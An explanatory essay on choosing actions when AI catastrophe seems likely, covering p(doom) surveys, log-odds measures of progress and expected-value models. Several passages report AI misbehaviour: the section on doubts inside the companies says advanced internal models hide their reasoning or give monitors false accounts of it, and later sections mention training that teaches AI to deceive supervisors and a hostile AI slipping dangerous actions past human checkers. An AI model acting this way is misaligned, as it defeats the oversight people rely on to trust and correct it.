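# How to choose useful actions when catastrophe is the expected outcome

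## Who expects catastrophe, and what that forecast leaves undecided

Here, an AI catastrophe means that advanced artificial intelligence kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future away from humanity. Some people in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent this, think they will probably fail. They still have to decide which research projects to pick, what to advise governments and how to spend donations, and they can't make those decisions from the forecast alone.

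People who forecast catastrophe usually state the forecast as a probability between 0 and 100%. This number is a degree of belief, because extinction can happen only once and nobody can count how often it occurs. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of survival would think it fair to stake 1 on survival against 19 on catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. People in the field call the probability of catastrophe p(doom), and the survival probability is one minus p(doom). "Doom" has no fixed meaning. Scribner (2026) noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

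### The case for expecting the worst

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, who set out their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train AI systems on tasks that people can grade, in settings where mistakes do little harm. A far more capable system will have options it never had in training, including ways to overpower governments. In their view, its training does not determine how it will use those options, and most of the goals it might pursue are incompatible with human survival. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants but did not stop people from inventing condoms. They also do not expect AI to solve the problem, because a system able to do so would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and nobody could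 trust such a system until the problem was already solved.

An online reply, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, grants that AI takeover is plausible but disputes Yudkowsky's confidence in it, which the reply puts at more than 98%. It points out that models trained to follow instructions in one narrow area already follow them in others, such as programming or a different language. It also argues that people would need only one trustworthy system about as capable as a good researcher, which could build a slightly better trustworthy successor, and so on, so they would not have to control a vastly superior mind in one step. By its account, the arguments in Yudkowsky's book are compatible with any probability of takeover between 10% and 90%.

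One defender of the book argued in the comments that wide uncertainty can simply mean that someone has not followed the argument. A person who has not thought about the last digit of 139 factorial (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139) might give each digit an equal chance, but the last digit is 0 because the product includes a factor of 10. The same commenter objected that the chain of successors takes its first link for granted, because nobody knows how to check whether an AI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) is sound or a way of escaping oversight. This second objection is stronger than the first, because anyone can verify the point about factorials in a minute, whereas people who know the argument about AI well still disagree about it.

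### How much of the field agrees

Published lists of individual estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at above 80%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, at below 0.01%. Scribner's list from September 2026 adds the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25%. The estimates in such lists use different definitions and time spans, and details get lost when people repeat them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the statement accurately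 but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030.

Surveys give a better idea of how common each view is. For AI researchers in general, the usual reference is still *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace and colleagues in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that there were four versions of the question, and that the median was 5% on three and 10% on the fourth.

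Those answers are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers forecasting questions in repeated waves, considered a different event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% probability by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Given the past year, the rapid scenario is the more relevant one, but even in that scenario the median expert does not expect such a catastrophe.

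People who work on existential risk are gloomier. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting of leaders in that area gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. About three quarters said 50% or lower, and nine said 70% or more. The organisers had invited people who already took these risks seriously, so the median is probably higher than a wider group's would be. Self-selection can push answers higher still. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard University gave a median of about 50% before the event began.

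In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers that didn't ask for probabilities. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, while malicious use and misuse each drew about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues think that questions about the probability of extinction hide the diversity of researchers' concerns. But their own question doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is, since a person can put it at 5% and still worry more about fraud next year.

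These forecasts do not neatly predict what researchers want done. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. If the other surveys are roughly right, many of those researchers do not expect a catastrophe but think a modest risk of losing everything is reason enough to slow or stop.

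It is hard to know whose numbers to trust. Forecasters are usually judged on calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred separate events, and about ten occur, the forecaster is well calibrated. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because it can happen only once and would leave nobody to check them. Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions, but skill at predicting next year's software may not carry over to predicting extinction. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone offering such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Harford (2026) is more dismissive in *The problem with P(doom)*, asking why people don't "just make up a number".

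### Doubts inside the companies

Some of the people who build AI systems have recently come to share the pessimists' fears. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people who knew the internal debates, described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced of these models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said their executives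 had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that hurts its own interests. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither reply contradicts the employees' main complaint. The report is limited as evidence about extinction, because anonymous sources cannot show what share of the staff agrees with them, and a person can think a model too dangerous to release without thinking that humanity will probably die.

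### Two forecasts that share a name

A person who states a p(doom) may mean the probability of catastrophe by default, if nobody adds effort beyond what is already under way. Or they may mean the probability all things considered, taking into account the laws, research and changes of heart that will probably come.

Forecasts of catastrophe can change greatly with the effort assumed to prevent it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several anonymous rounds, seeing each other's reasons before revising. The same experts rated two scenarios that differed only in the assumed effort. If organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. If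 the same bodies made what MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts", that number fell to five. The percentages are averages of opinion, and the study counts harm as catastrophic from about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction.

Each scenario assumes either that the new measures arrive or that they don't, so an overall forecast also depends on how likely they are to arrive. Suppose someone expects catastrophe with probability 40% if nobody adds effort and 20% if governments act, and thinks governments are as likely to act as not. Their overall forecast is then 30%. They could truthfully quote any of the three numbers as their p(doom), and a listener couldn't tell which one they meant.

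Confusing the default forecast with the overall forecast leads to mistakes in both directions. A newcomer who hears "10%" from an optimist may conclude that more work is unnecessary, even though the optimist is counting on years of hard work by other people. If enough newcomers reason that way, the work will not happen and the 10% will have been too low. Now suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 97% by default and 95% overall. The pessimist expects everyone's efforts, including their own, to lower the chance by two percentage points. Anyone who treats the 95% as the default and then adjusts for those efforts counts them twice.

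### A level does not choose between actions

Suppose a researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 95%, not counting the effect of their own work over the coming year. They can choose between two projects that require the same resources. The first would leave the probability of survival at 5%, and the second would raise it to 5.5%. The second project is better, even though catastrophe remains far more likely than survival with either one. It would also be better if the researcher had started at a 20% probability of catastrophe and the projects had the same effects, because it would raise the probability of survival by the same half a percentage point, from 80% to 80.5%.

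A forecast gives the probability of catastrophe, but choosing between actions depends on how much each would change that probability. The change per unit of money or work is the action's marginal impact. The 95% forecast is the same starting point for every action, so it cancels out when they are compared.

Real projects rarely guarantee a gain of half a point. Safety research might help, but it might also let developers build dangerous systems sooner. The standard way to combine such possibilities is to calculate the expected value by multiplying each result by its probability and adding the products. If the second project has a 60% chance of adding one percentage point and a 40% chance of taking away a quarter of a point, its expected effect is 0.6 minus 0.1, also half a point.

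In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, is very worried about extinction. Gowers was less worried and did not know how worried he ought to be, but his argument does not depend on the answer. If mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. Two people with different estimates of the risk could back the same institute because both thought it might make a difference.

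Nobody can measure a change in risk of a tenth of a percentage point, and multiplying any guess by eight billion lives makes it look impressive, so the calculation is a poor way to show that a project is worth doing at all. It works better for comparing projects that face the same stakes. An error in the overall probability of catastrophe matters less in that comparison because it shifts both sides together. An error in the estimated difference directly changes the result, and the estimate can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Critics of p(doom) have mostly questioned the overall probability, but the marginal impact is the less reliable number for anyone making a decision.

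The current probability of survival still matters indirectly, because the same year of work may change it more when the outcome is finely balanced than when it is nearly settled. For this reason, some researchers prefer to measure progress in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

People who expect catastrophe typically go wrong in one of two ways, and a sound method for choosing actions has to guard against both. The first is giving up. A researcher sees that the second project would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 5% to 5.5%, treats the half-point gain as zero, and does nothing, even though that gain is the only number that matters to the choice. The second is false confidence. A researcher who cannot bear the 95% chance of catastrophe puts all their effort into the second project and comes to believe that it will work. If a third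 project then turns up that would add a full point, twice as much, this researcher is unlikely to switch, because someone who already expects to succeed has no reason to compare projects.

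## How much a small improvement in the odds is worth

People in AI safety often picture the effect of work on the odds of survival as an S-shaped success curve. The curve is steepest in the middle, where the outcome could easily go either way, and flat at both ends, where the outcome is nearly settled.

### The success curve

The curve comes from a simple model. Let x stand for progress, meaning how good humanity's safety work has become, and d for difficulty, meaning how good the work has to be. Luck also plays a part, so work that falls somewhat short of d may still be enough, and work that goes beyond d may still fail. A common choice for the survival probability, p, is the logistic function:

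p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − x))

Here e is about 2.718. When progress equals difficulty, p is 50%. As progress falls further below difficulty, p shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

Rearranging the formula gives p / (1 − p) = e^(x − d). The left side is the odds of survival, and its logarithm, the log-odds, is x − d. One unit of progress therefore always adds one unit of log-odds, but the amount it adds to the probability depends on the starting point. A small step that raises the odds by a fraction h changes the probability from p to p(1 + h) / (1 + ph), which is very close to p + h × p(1 − p). The slope of the curve is therefore p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability of survival is 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The same small step adds about 25 times as much probability at 50% as at 1%.

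Log-odds are easier to read in base 2, where the unit is the bit and one bit doubles the odds.

| Survival before | Odds before | Survival after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 97.4% | 2.4 |
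| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Improving the odds by one bit adds twice as much probability from 1% as from 99%, even though the curve has the same slope at both points. A bit is a large enough step that the slope changes along the way, and the curve gets steeper going up from 1% but flatter going up from 99%.

While survival is unlikely, each bit also makes the others more valuable. Seven projects that each double the odds would raise the probability of survival from 1% to 56%. The first would add one percentage point and the seventh would add 17, even though the seventh project might be no better than the first. This is one reason to keep the default forecast separate from the overall forecast. If other people were certain to supply six of those bits, a newcomer's bit would raise the probability from 39% to 56%, and the newcomer would greatly undervalue it by counting only the one point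 it adds to the default forecast.

Nobody has measured this curve, so its exact shape is an assumption. Paul Christiano has given one argument for it. He assumes that research must exceed some threshold of quality, that its possible quality follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails), and that more work shifts the whole distribution upwards. Each unit of work then adds the same log-odds, wherever the threshold lies. With a normal distribution, the log-odds added would vary, and the slope at 1% would be a fifteenth of the slope at 50%, instead of a twenty-fifth. In both cases work raises the probability of success much less at 1% than at 50%, but the precise ratio depends on the distribution assumed.

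### Counting progress in bits

In April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed that people who expect humanity not to survive should measure their work by how much it raises humanity's log-odds of survival. He called the units dignity points because he presented the goal as helping humanity die with slightly more dignity, which people could achieve even if survival was out of reach. In his example, a project that "doubles humanity's chance of survival from 0% to 0%" earns one bit. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% would count, though both figures round to 0%.

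He had a practical reason, as well as an emotional one, for wanting a measure that counts preparation even when no single project looks likely to save anyone. His picture of the problem might be wrong in some basic way that makes survival easier than he thinks, and people could take advantage of that only if they had already done much of the work.

In the comments, Christiano disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's claims about AI but liked the unit, because it helps people with very different forecasts talk to each other. He imagined a major research success that might cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano would say the success had halved the risk and Yudkowsky would say it had removed about a hundredth of it, so they would sound as if they disagreed about the research even though both considered it important.

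The same success would raise Christiano's estimate of humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 90%, and Yudkowsky's from 1% to 2%. The first gain is ten times the second in percentage points, but they are nearly equal in log-odds. Christiano's odds rise from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25, or 1.17 bits, and Yudkowsky's rise from 1:99 to 2:98, a factor of 2.02, or 1.01 bits. Christiano concluded that people conflate how much a piece of work helps with how doomed humanity is anyway, and that the real disagreement is mostly about the second.

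Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 provides 3.32 bits, since it rules out nine digits in ten. Someone who believes there are three dials needs 6.64 more bits, and someone who believes there are ten needs almost 30. They agree on how many bits the digit provides, but that doesn't settle whether it was worth the effort to learn. Knowing it raises the chance that a single random guess opens the lock by 0.9 percentage points if there are three dials, and by about a ten-millionth of that if there are ten.

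The two sides also have to agree on what the research achieved. A pessimist who thinks the solved problem was never the hard part will credit the research with close to zero bits, and the two sides will still disagree, now about how many bits it was worth.

### Both measures rank actions alike

Commenters asked Yudkowsky whether counting in log-odds would ever recommend a different action from simply maximising the chance of survival. For a single overall survival probability, it never does. If action A leaves the survival probability at a, and action B leaves it at a lower value b, then 1 − a is smaller than 1 − b. The fraction a / (1 − a) therefore has a larger numerator and a smaller denominator than b / (1 − b), so A leaves better odds. A larger number has a larger logarithm, so A leaves higher log-odds too. The same steps work in reverse, so an action that leaves higher log-odds also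 leaves a higher chance of survival.

For a researcher who starts from a 5% chance of survival, a project that raises it to 5.5% adds 0.145 bits of log odds, and one that raises it to 6% adds 0.278 bits. The second project's gain is twice as large in percentage points and about 1.9 times as large in bits, so it is the better choice on either scale. A gain of 0.145 bits may feel more encouraging than half a percentage point, but it gives the researcher no more reason to choose the project.

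The measures can disagree when someone averages the log-odds of a project's possible results. In one commenter's example, a risky plan is equally likely to lead to a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, and a safe plan leads to 0.5% for certain. The risky plan is better because its overall chance is 0.55%. But the average of its two log-odds corresponds to a chance of only 0.32%, so anyone who ranks plans by average log-odds will pick the safe one and leave humanity with a slightly lower chance of survival. When survival is very likely, the error reverses, and averaging log-odds would favour an even gamble between 99% and 99.9% over a certain 99.5%, although the gamble gives 99.45% overall.

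Yudkowsky replied that the averaging can be sensible as a short-term rule, just as a gambler who expects many more bets should avoid risking everything on the next one. He said this requires later opportunities to multiply the odds, no later opportunities to add a lump of probability all at once, and a long enough run for the gains to level off.

The same two plans show how much those conditions matter. The risky plan wins by 0.55% to 0.5% if nobody improves the odds afterwards, and it still wins if people later double the odds four times. After five doublings the safe plan is very slightly ahead, and after ten it leads by 84% to 71%. By then the risky plan's 1% branch is on the flat top of the curve, so it cannot gain enough to make up for the 0.1% branch.

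This defence therefore doesn't help a convinced pessimist much. Someone who confidently expects ten more doublings does not expect catastrophe, because their overall forecast for the safe plan is already 84% survival. The commenter who raised the example similarly argued that anyone who really expects such gains should raise their estimate of survival now. Someone whose overall forecast stays near 1% should average the probabilities first and convert the result into bits afterwards, if at all.

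The measures also disagree when survival competes with something else. For someone who starts at a 1% chance of survival, one bit adds about one percentage point, or roughly 80 million lives in expectation with eight billion people alive. Starting from one in a million, the same bit is worth 8,000 lives, and from one in a billion it is worth eight. A donor who could save a hundred lives some other way for the same money should buy the bit in the first two cases and refuse it in the third. Treating every bit as equally valuable would hide this difference. However, the donor should refuse only when the starting chance is extremely low. At 1%, a bit is still an excellent use of money if it costs roughly what it would at a higher starting chance.

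### Whether humanity is on the steep part

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity was not at the bottom of the curve. He gave it a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He did not mean this as a reason to relax, since extra effort does the most good when events could easily go either way.

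Karnofsky argued that developers might first build AI systems with roughly human-level abilities that do what their makers intend. He thought this could turn out to be easy or extremely hard, and he named measures that might be enough with some luck, including training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous and searching hard for situations in which a system misbehaves. Trustworthy systems could then outnumber untrustworthy ones and take over much of the safety research, monitoring and computer security. Imperfect measures can still prevent harm, and Karnofsky, who expected plenty of blunders, pointed out that successful human ventures usually look messy up close.

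One part of this case is weaker now than when Karnofsky made it. At the time, developers trained their best models mainly to predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning, in which a system gets rewards for good results. He considered that favourable, because rewarding an AI for results over long, unsupervised tasks could teach it to deceive its supervisors. He guessed that developers would move towards that kind of training, and they have. The employees who told Mills in November 2026 about models that hide their reasoning were describing the sort of behaviour Karnofsky worried about.

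Another part of the disagreement never depended on the training methods. Karnofsky thinks takeover is a fairly specific event, so people who are nearly certain of it need to give everyone else a strong argument. Pessimists can demand the same of him, because they think a future in which vastly superior machines leave people in charge is the more specific event. Calling either outcome specific doesn't settle the disagreement.

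The practical disagreement is about what kinds of work can help. Karnofsky described a common attitude among pessimists, that only a miracle can save humanity and so nothing matters except buying time for it and finding brilliant people who might produce it. He thinks many ordinary things help too, such as enforcing safety standards, communicating well and having a good reputation with regulators. That belief does not follow from the position on the curve alone, because the slope shows how much a given step of progress adds to the chance of survival, not which projects produce progress. Someone could accept or reject Karnofsky's whole list whether they put the chance of survival at 1% or 50%.

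The slopes also differ less than such a heated argument might suggest. At Karnofsky's lower limit of 10%, a small step is worth nine times as much as at 1%, and about a third as much as at 50%. The progress two projects make could easily differ by more than that.

### From progress to money and work

Donors and researchers can add working hours but can't add progress directly, and the early hours may achieve more than the later ones. A simple assumption is that each doubling of total effort adds one bit, which means it doubles the odds of survival. The odds are then E / D, where E is the effort so far and D is the effort that would make survival as likely as catastrophe. The probability of survival is E / (E + D).

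While E is tiny compared with D, each extra hour adds about 1 / D to the probability, nearly the same amount as the hour before it. The probability therefore rises in an almost straight line when plotted against hours, then levels off, even though the flat bottom of the curve plotted against progress makes early work look useless. If the first thousand researchers barely raised the probability, the second thousand may still add about as much as the first.

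Uncertainty about D also affects the value of an extra year of work. Suppose someone has no idea whether the problem needs 100 researcher-years or 100,000. They could reasonably give each doubling of effort an equal chance of being the one that solves it. The range from 100 to 102,400 researcher-years contains ten doublings, so each has a 10% chance. The first doubling takes 100 extra years, so each of those years adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. The last takes 51,200, so each adds about 0.0002 points. Under this assumption, the chance of success grows with the logarithm of effort, and the value of one more year is inversely proportional to the effort already spent.

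A commenter applied this reasoning to a published estimate of what one AI safety researcher achieves. The estimate was a 10% chance that the research community would avert a disaster, divided by the expected number of researchers. This average is the wrong number for somebody deciding whether to join, because 500 people would probably achieve much more than half of what 1,000 would. The commenter suggested spreading the community's chance of success over doublings of the total work done, with each doubling cutting the risk by perhaps 5 to 10% of its current level. Suppose the risk is 50%, people have already done 1,000 years of work, and a doubling would remove a twentieth of the risk. That doubling would cut the risk by 2.5 percentage points, and one more year of work would cut it by about 0.0036 points, which is a one in 28,000 chance of making the difference.

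Another commenter objected that nobody knows the shape of this relationship and that returns may increase until the effort is large enough. A brilliant researcher working alone might have no hope of solving the problem, while an organisation built around the same ideas might succeed. The objection is fair, and it matters most to pessimists, who tend to think that only a large, serious effort could work. But it helps a newcomer's case only if others are likely to join, since one person's contribution is worth nothing if the organisation never forms. Spreading belief over doublings is a sensible default for someone who knows little about the problem, but specific knowledge about a project should override it.

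### What survival is worth if danger continues

Adding a percentage point to the chance of survival is worth more if a long future follows. Many people who work on extinction risk argue that the future could contain so many lives that even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth an astronomical amount. The philosopher David Thorstad showed that in a simple model from Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, this argument surprisingly doesn't get stronger as the risk gets higher.

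In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself, plus the expected value of later centuries, each of which is worth 1 − r times the one before. The sum v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² and so on equals v / r. Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to r(1 − f), and doesn't change the risk in later centuries. This raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r, so the project's expected value is f × r × v / r. The two r's cancel, leaving f × v.

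Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of one century's value, whatever the risk is. If the risk is 20%, the cut raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and surviving is worth five centuries' value. If the risk is 1%, the cut adds only a tenth of a point, but surviving is worth a hundred centuries' value. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth just one century's value. A higher risk leaves more to reduce, but it also makes survival worth less, because whatever people save now will probably be lost soon afterwards.

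A small improvement is worth less to a pessimist if projects add a fixed amount to the log-odds of survival instead of cutting the risk r by a fixed fraction. A small step h then adds h × r(1 − r) to the chance of survival, and multiplying by the value of the future, v / r, gives h × (1 − r) × v. In this model the step is worth fifty times as much to someone who expects a 50% chance of surviving the century as to someone who expects 1%. Although the success curve is symmetrical, a step near the top is worth more because a person there has a much longer future to protect.

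Survival is still important. A century of life for everyone on Earth is worth a great deal, and even a thousandth of that is about five weeks for each person. Thorstad disputes the claim that the value is astronomical, which depends on a very long future.

The usual reply is that the danger will not last. Suppose the risk falls after this century to a much lower level, q, per century. The stakes become v / q, and the project is worth f × v × r / q. With a later risk of 0.1% per century, this is 200 times the earlier answer if the risk now is 20%, and 950 times if it is 95%. On this assumption, pessimism does strengthen the case for cutting the risk by a given fraction.

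According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's work, reducing the risk would be overwhelmingly valuable only if the dangerous period lasted less than 50 centuries, later risk fell below 1% per century, and each century was more valuable than the one before. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad examined three arguments for it and found none convincing.

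How short the period must be depends on how dangerous it is. If the risk is 20% per century and the danger lasts ten centuries, the 200-fold advantage falls to about 28-fold. If it lasts 50 centuries, almost none of the advantage is left, because humanity would have only about one chance in 70,000 of getting through. If AI is far more dangerous than that, the advantage lasts only if the period is very short. It may be that short if humanity has to get through the arrival of superhuman AI only once and trustworthy AI would then keep other dangers under control. But the second condition needs a separate argument, because a 95% forecast of catastrophe is not a reason to believe it.

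Even slight belief in the hypothesis can keep the stakes high. In an online discussion, Thorstad considered someone who gives it a probability of one in 100,000. That divides the estimated advantage of work on the far future by 100,000, but might still leave the work ten billion times better than the alternatives. He did not think this argument alone would be enough to cancel the advantage, but hoped that several such discounts together would be. His caution is justified, although a conclusion that rests on a one-in-100,000 guess is hardly secure either. The dispute does not affect a choice between two projects that reduce the same risk in the same century.

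### Survival or a better future

The stakes matter when choosing between helping humanity survive and making the future better if it does. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, compares the two. It uses "flourishing" to mean a future close to the best humanity could achieve. The value of the future is approximately the chance of survival, S, multiplied by the chance of flourishing if humanity survives, F.

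Suppose equal effort adds equal log-odds to either the chance of survival, S, or the chance of flourishing given survival, F. Work on survival then adds value in proportion to S(1 − S) × F, and work on flourishing in proportion to F(1 − F) × S. The ratio of the first to the second is (1 − S) / (1 − F), so effort does more good on whichever is less likely. An optimist who puts survival at 80% and flourishing at 10% should find work on flourishing 4.5 times as valuable as work on survival, while a pessimist who puts survival at 5% and flourishing at 10% should find them almost equally valuable. Expecting catastrophe is therefore a weaker reason to concentrate on survival than it seems, unless one also expects the survivors to do well. With survival at 5% and flourishing at 50%, for example, work on survival is 1.9 times as valuable.

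This comparison treats S and F as known. Forethought points out that a 50% probability can describe two different situations. Members of a city council may be undecided about a bill, or they may be about to follow a mayor who has secretly decided. An outsider would give even odds in both cases, but lobbying the members is much more likely to work in the first. To allow for this, the group treats the true chance of success as unknown and averages the slope over its possible values. The average slope equals m(1 − m) minus the variance, where m is the average chance and the variance measures how widely the possible values spread around it.

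The correction can be very large. If the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the average is 50% but the variance is 0.24. Subtracting the variance lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.01, the same as for someone who knows that the chance is 1%. A 50% forecast puts someone on the steep part of the curve only when the council is undecided. The same warning applies to Karnofsky's optimism about AI.

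Using its best guesses, Forethought finds that this uncertainty reduces the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%. The reduction for survival is smaller, because people know more about it. Humanity has come close to nuclear war, for example, which makes it hard to believe that survival is guaranteed. The correction makes work on survival look about twice as good relative to work on flourishing. The guesses behind that figure are rough, and the calculation assumes that people have equal control over the log-odds of both. Control over different problems varies enormously, so good evidence about a particular project should easily outweigh a factor of two.

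The value of a survival project also depends on the circumstances in which it works, because the chance of survival is multiplied by the chance that the survivors flourish. Adding one percentage point to the chance of survival where flourishing has a 50% chance is worth more than adding two points where it has a 10% chance. This favours projects that succeed in circumstances where the survivors would do well.

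Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on AI risk, used a related argument to favour preventing catastrophe. He was responding to the view that a good future is fragile because its value is a product of many factors, any of which could ruin it. If so, he replied, fixing one factor still leaves the others wrong. Raising the future from a ten-billionth of its potential to a billionth multiplies its value by ten but achieves almost nothing. Most of the value lies in the possibility that things tend to go right by themselves, in which case the important job is to stop a catastrophe from interrupting them.

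The philosopher William MacAskill, in a reply collected in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, accepted this for a hundred factors but doubted it for five. The arithmetic supports him. If each of five factors halves the value of the future, about 3% of it remains, and fixing one factor raises that to about 6%. With a hundred such factors, fixing ninety would still leave only about 0.1%.

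## Which possible worlds to plan for

A low estimate of the chance of survival is usually an average over several guesses about how hard the problem is. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that the world is a hard one, where humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and gives the other 10% to an easier world, where the chance is 40%. The average chance of survival is then about 4.1%. Now suppose a project would double the odds of survival, a one-bit improvement, in whichever world is real.

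| World | Belief in it | Survival before | Survival after one bit | Gain in that world | Gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 0.09 points |
| Easier | 10% | 40% | 57.1% | 17.1 points | 1.71 points |

The project adds about 1.8 percentage points overall, and 95% of that comes from the easier world. The hard world is nine times as likely, but one bit does about 170 times as much good in the easier one. The researcher should therefore choose projects mainly by how useful they would be in the easier world.

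Anyone who replaces the two worlds with a single number will misjudge the project. A researcher who plans only for the most likely world will think the project adds 0.1 points, about an eighteenth of the gain their own beliefs imply. If they instead treat the 4.1% average as the known chance in a single world, they will expect the project to raise it to 7.9%, a gain of 3.8 points, which is about twice the correct gain.

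In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, the forum writer finm (2024) warned mainly that relying on a single estimate of a problem's difficulty can lead people to overvalue extra effort. People sometimes argue that the world is not on track to solve a problem but that one more push would solve it, and they credit the push with the whole value of a solution. If the effort required could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, that push probably won't make the difference. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had earlier modelled problems that are solved only once effort reaches an unknown threshold, replied that a single estimate can also make people too pessimistic. If someone's best guess is that humanity will fail even with their help, the outlook becomes less bleak once they count the worlds where the problem is easier than they think.

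### Surprisingly good worlds and surprisingly bad ones

In 2021 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a version of this argument that applies to optimists too. Because the success curve is steepest at 50%, he advised people to aim their work at worlds where the outcome could go either way. Those worlds are better than expected for someone who puts the chance of doom above 50%, and worse than expected for someone who puts it below. This explains why a researcher who thinks AI will probably turn out fine may still spend years on scenarios they consider unlikely.

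Shlegeris distinguished this reason for planning around bad outcomes from others that people confuse with it, such as the possibility that an opponent is looking for weaknesses. If a hostile AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a dangerous action that they miss, however rare such actions are. Training an AI is different because it isn't aimed at producing a hostile one. If half of the systems it might produce are safe, people have an even chance of getting a safe one. Shlegeris admitted that he had recently confused these two cases.

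Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is rarely true, but a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Similarly, AI researchers sometimes assume that they will have no tools for reading an AI's internal workings.

Mary Phuong, who commented on Shlegeris's draft, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the worlds where they do. The argument about a hostile opponent is a reason to expect trouble, while the argument from the slope of the curve is only a reason to choose where to work. An optimist who forgets this distinction may become gloomier after years of studying bad scenarios, without having learned any reason to think them more likely, and a pessimist who works on good scenarios can become falsely confident in the same way.

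A researcher replied in the comments that worlds with even odds of doom may not be the best target. If everyone else is already preparing for those worlds and nobody is preparing for worlds where the chance of doom is 90%, a newcomer should probably choose the neglected ones. Progress may also be easier in worlds where the chance of doom is only 10%. The same small shift in log-odds changes the probability of doom 2.8 times as much at 50% as at 10%, so work that shifts the log-odds three times as far in the 10% world does slightly more good there. The researcher added that many ideas, skills and organisations are useful in almost any world, which makes the choice of target less important.

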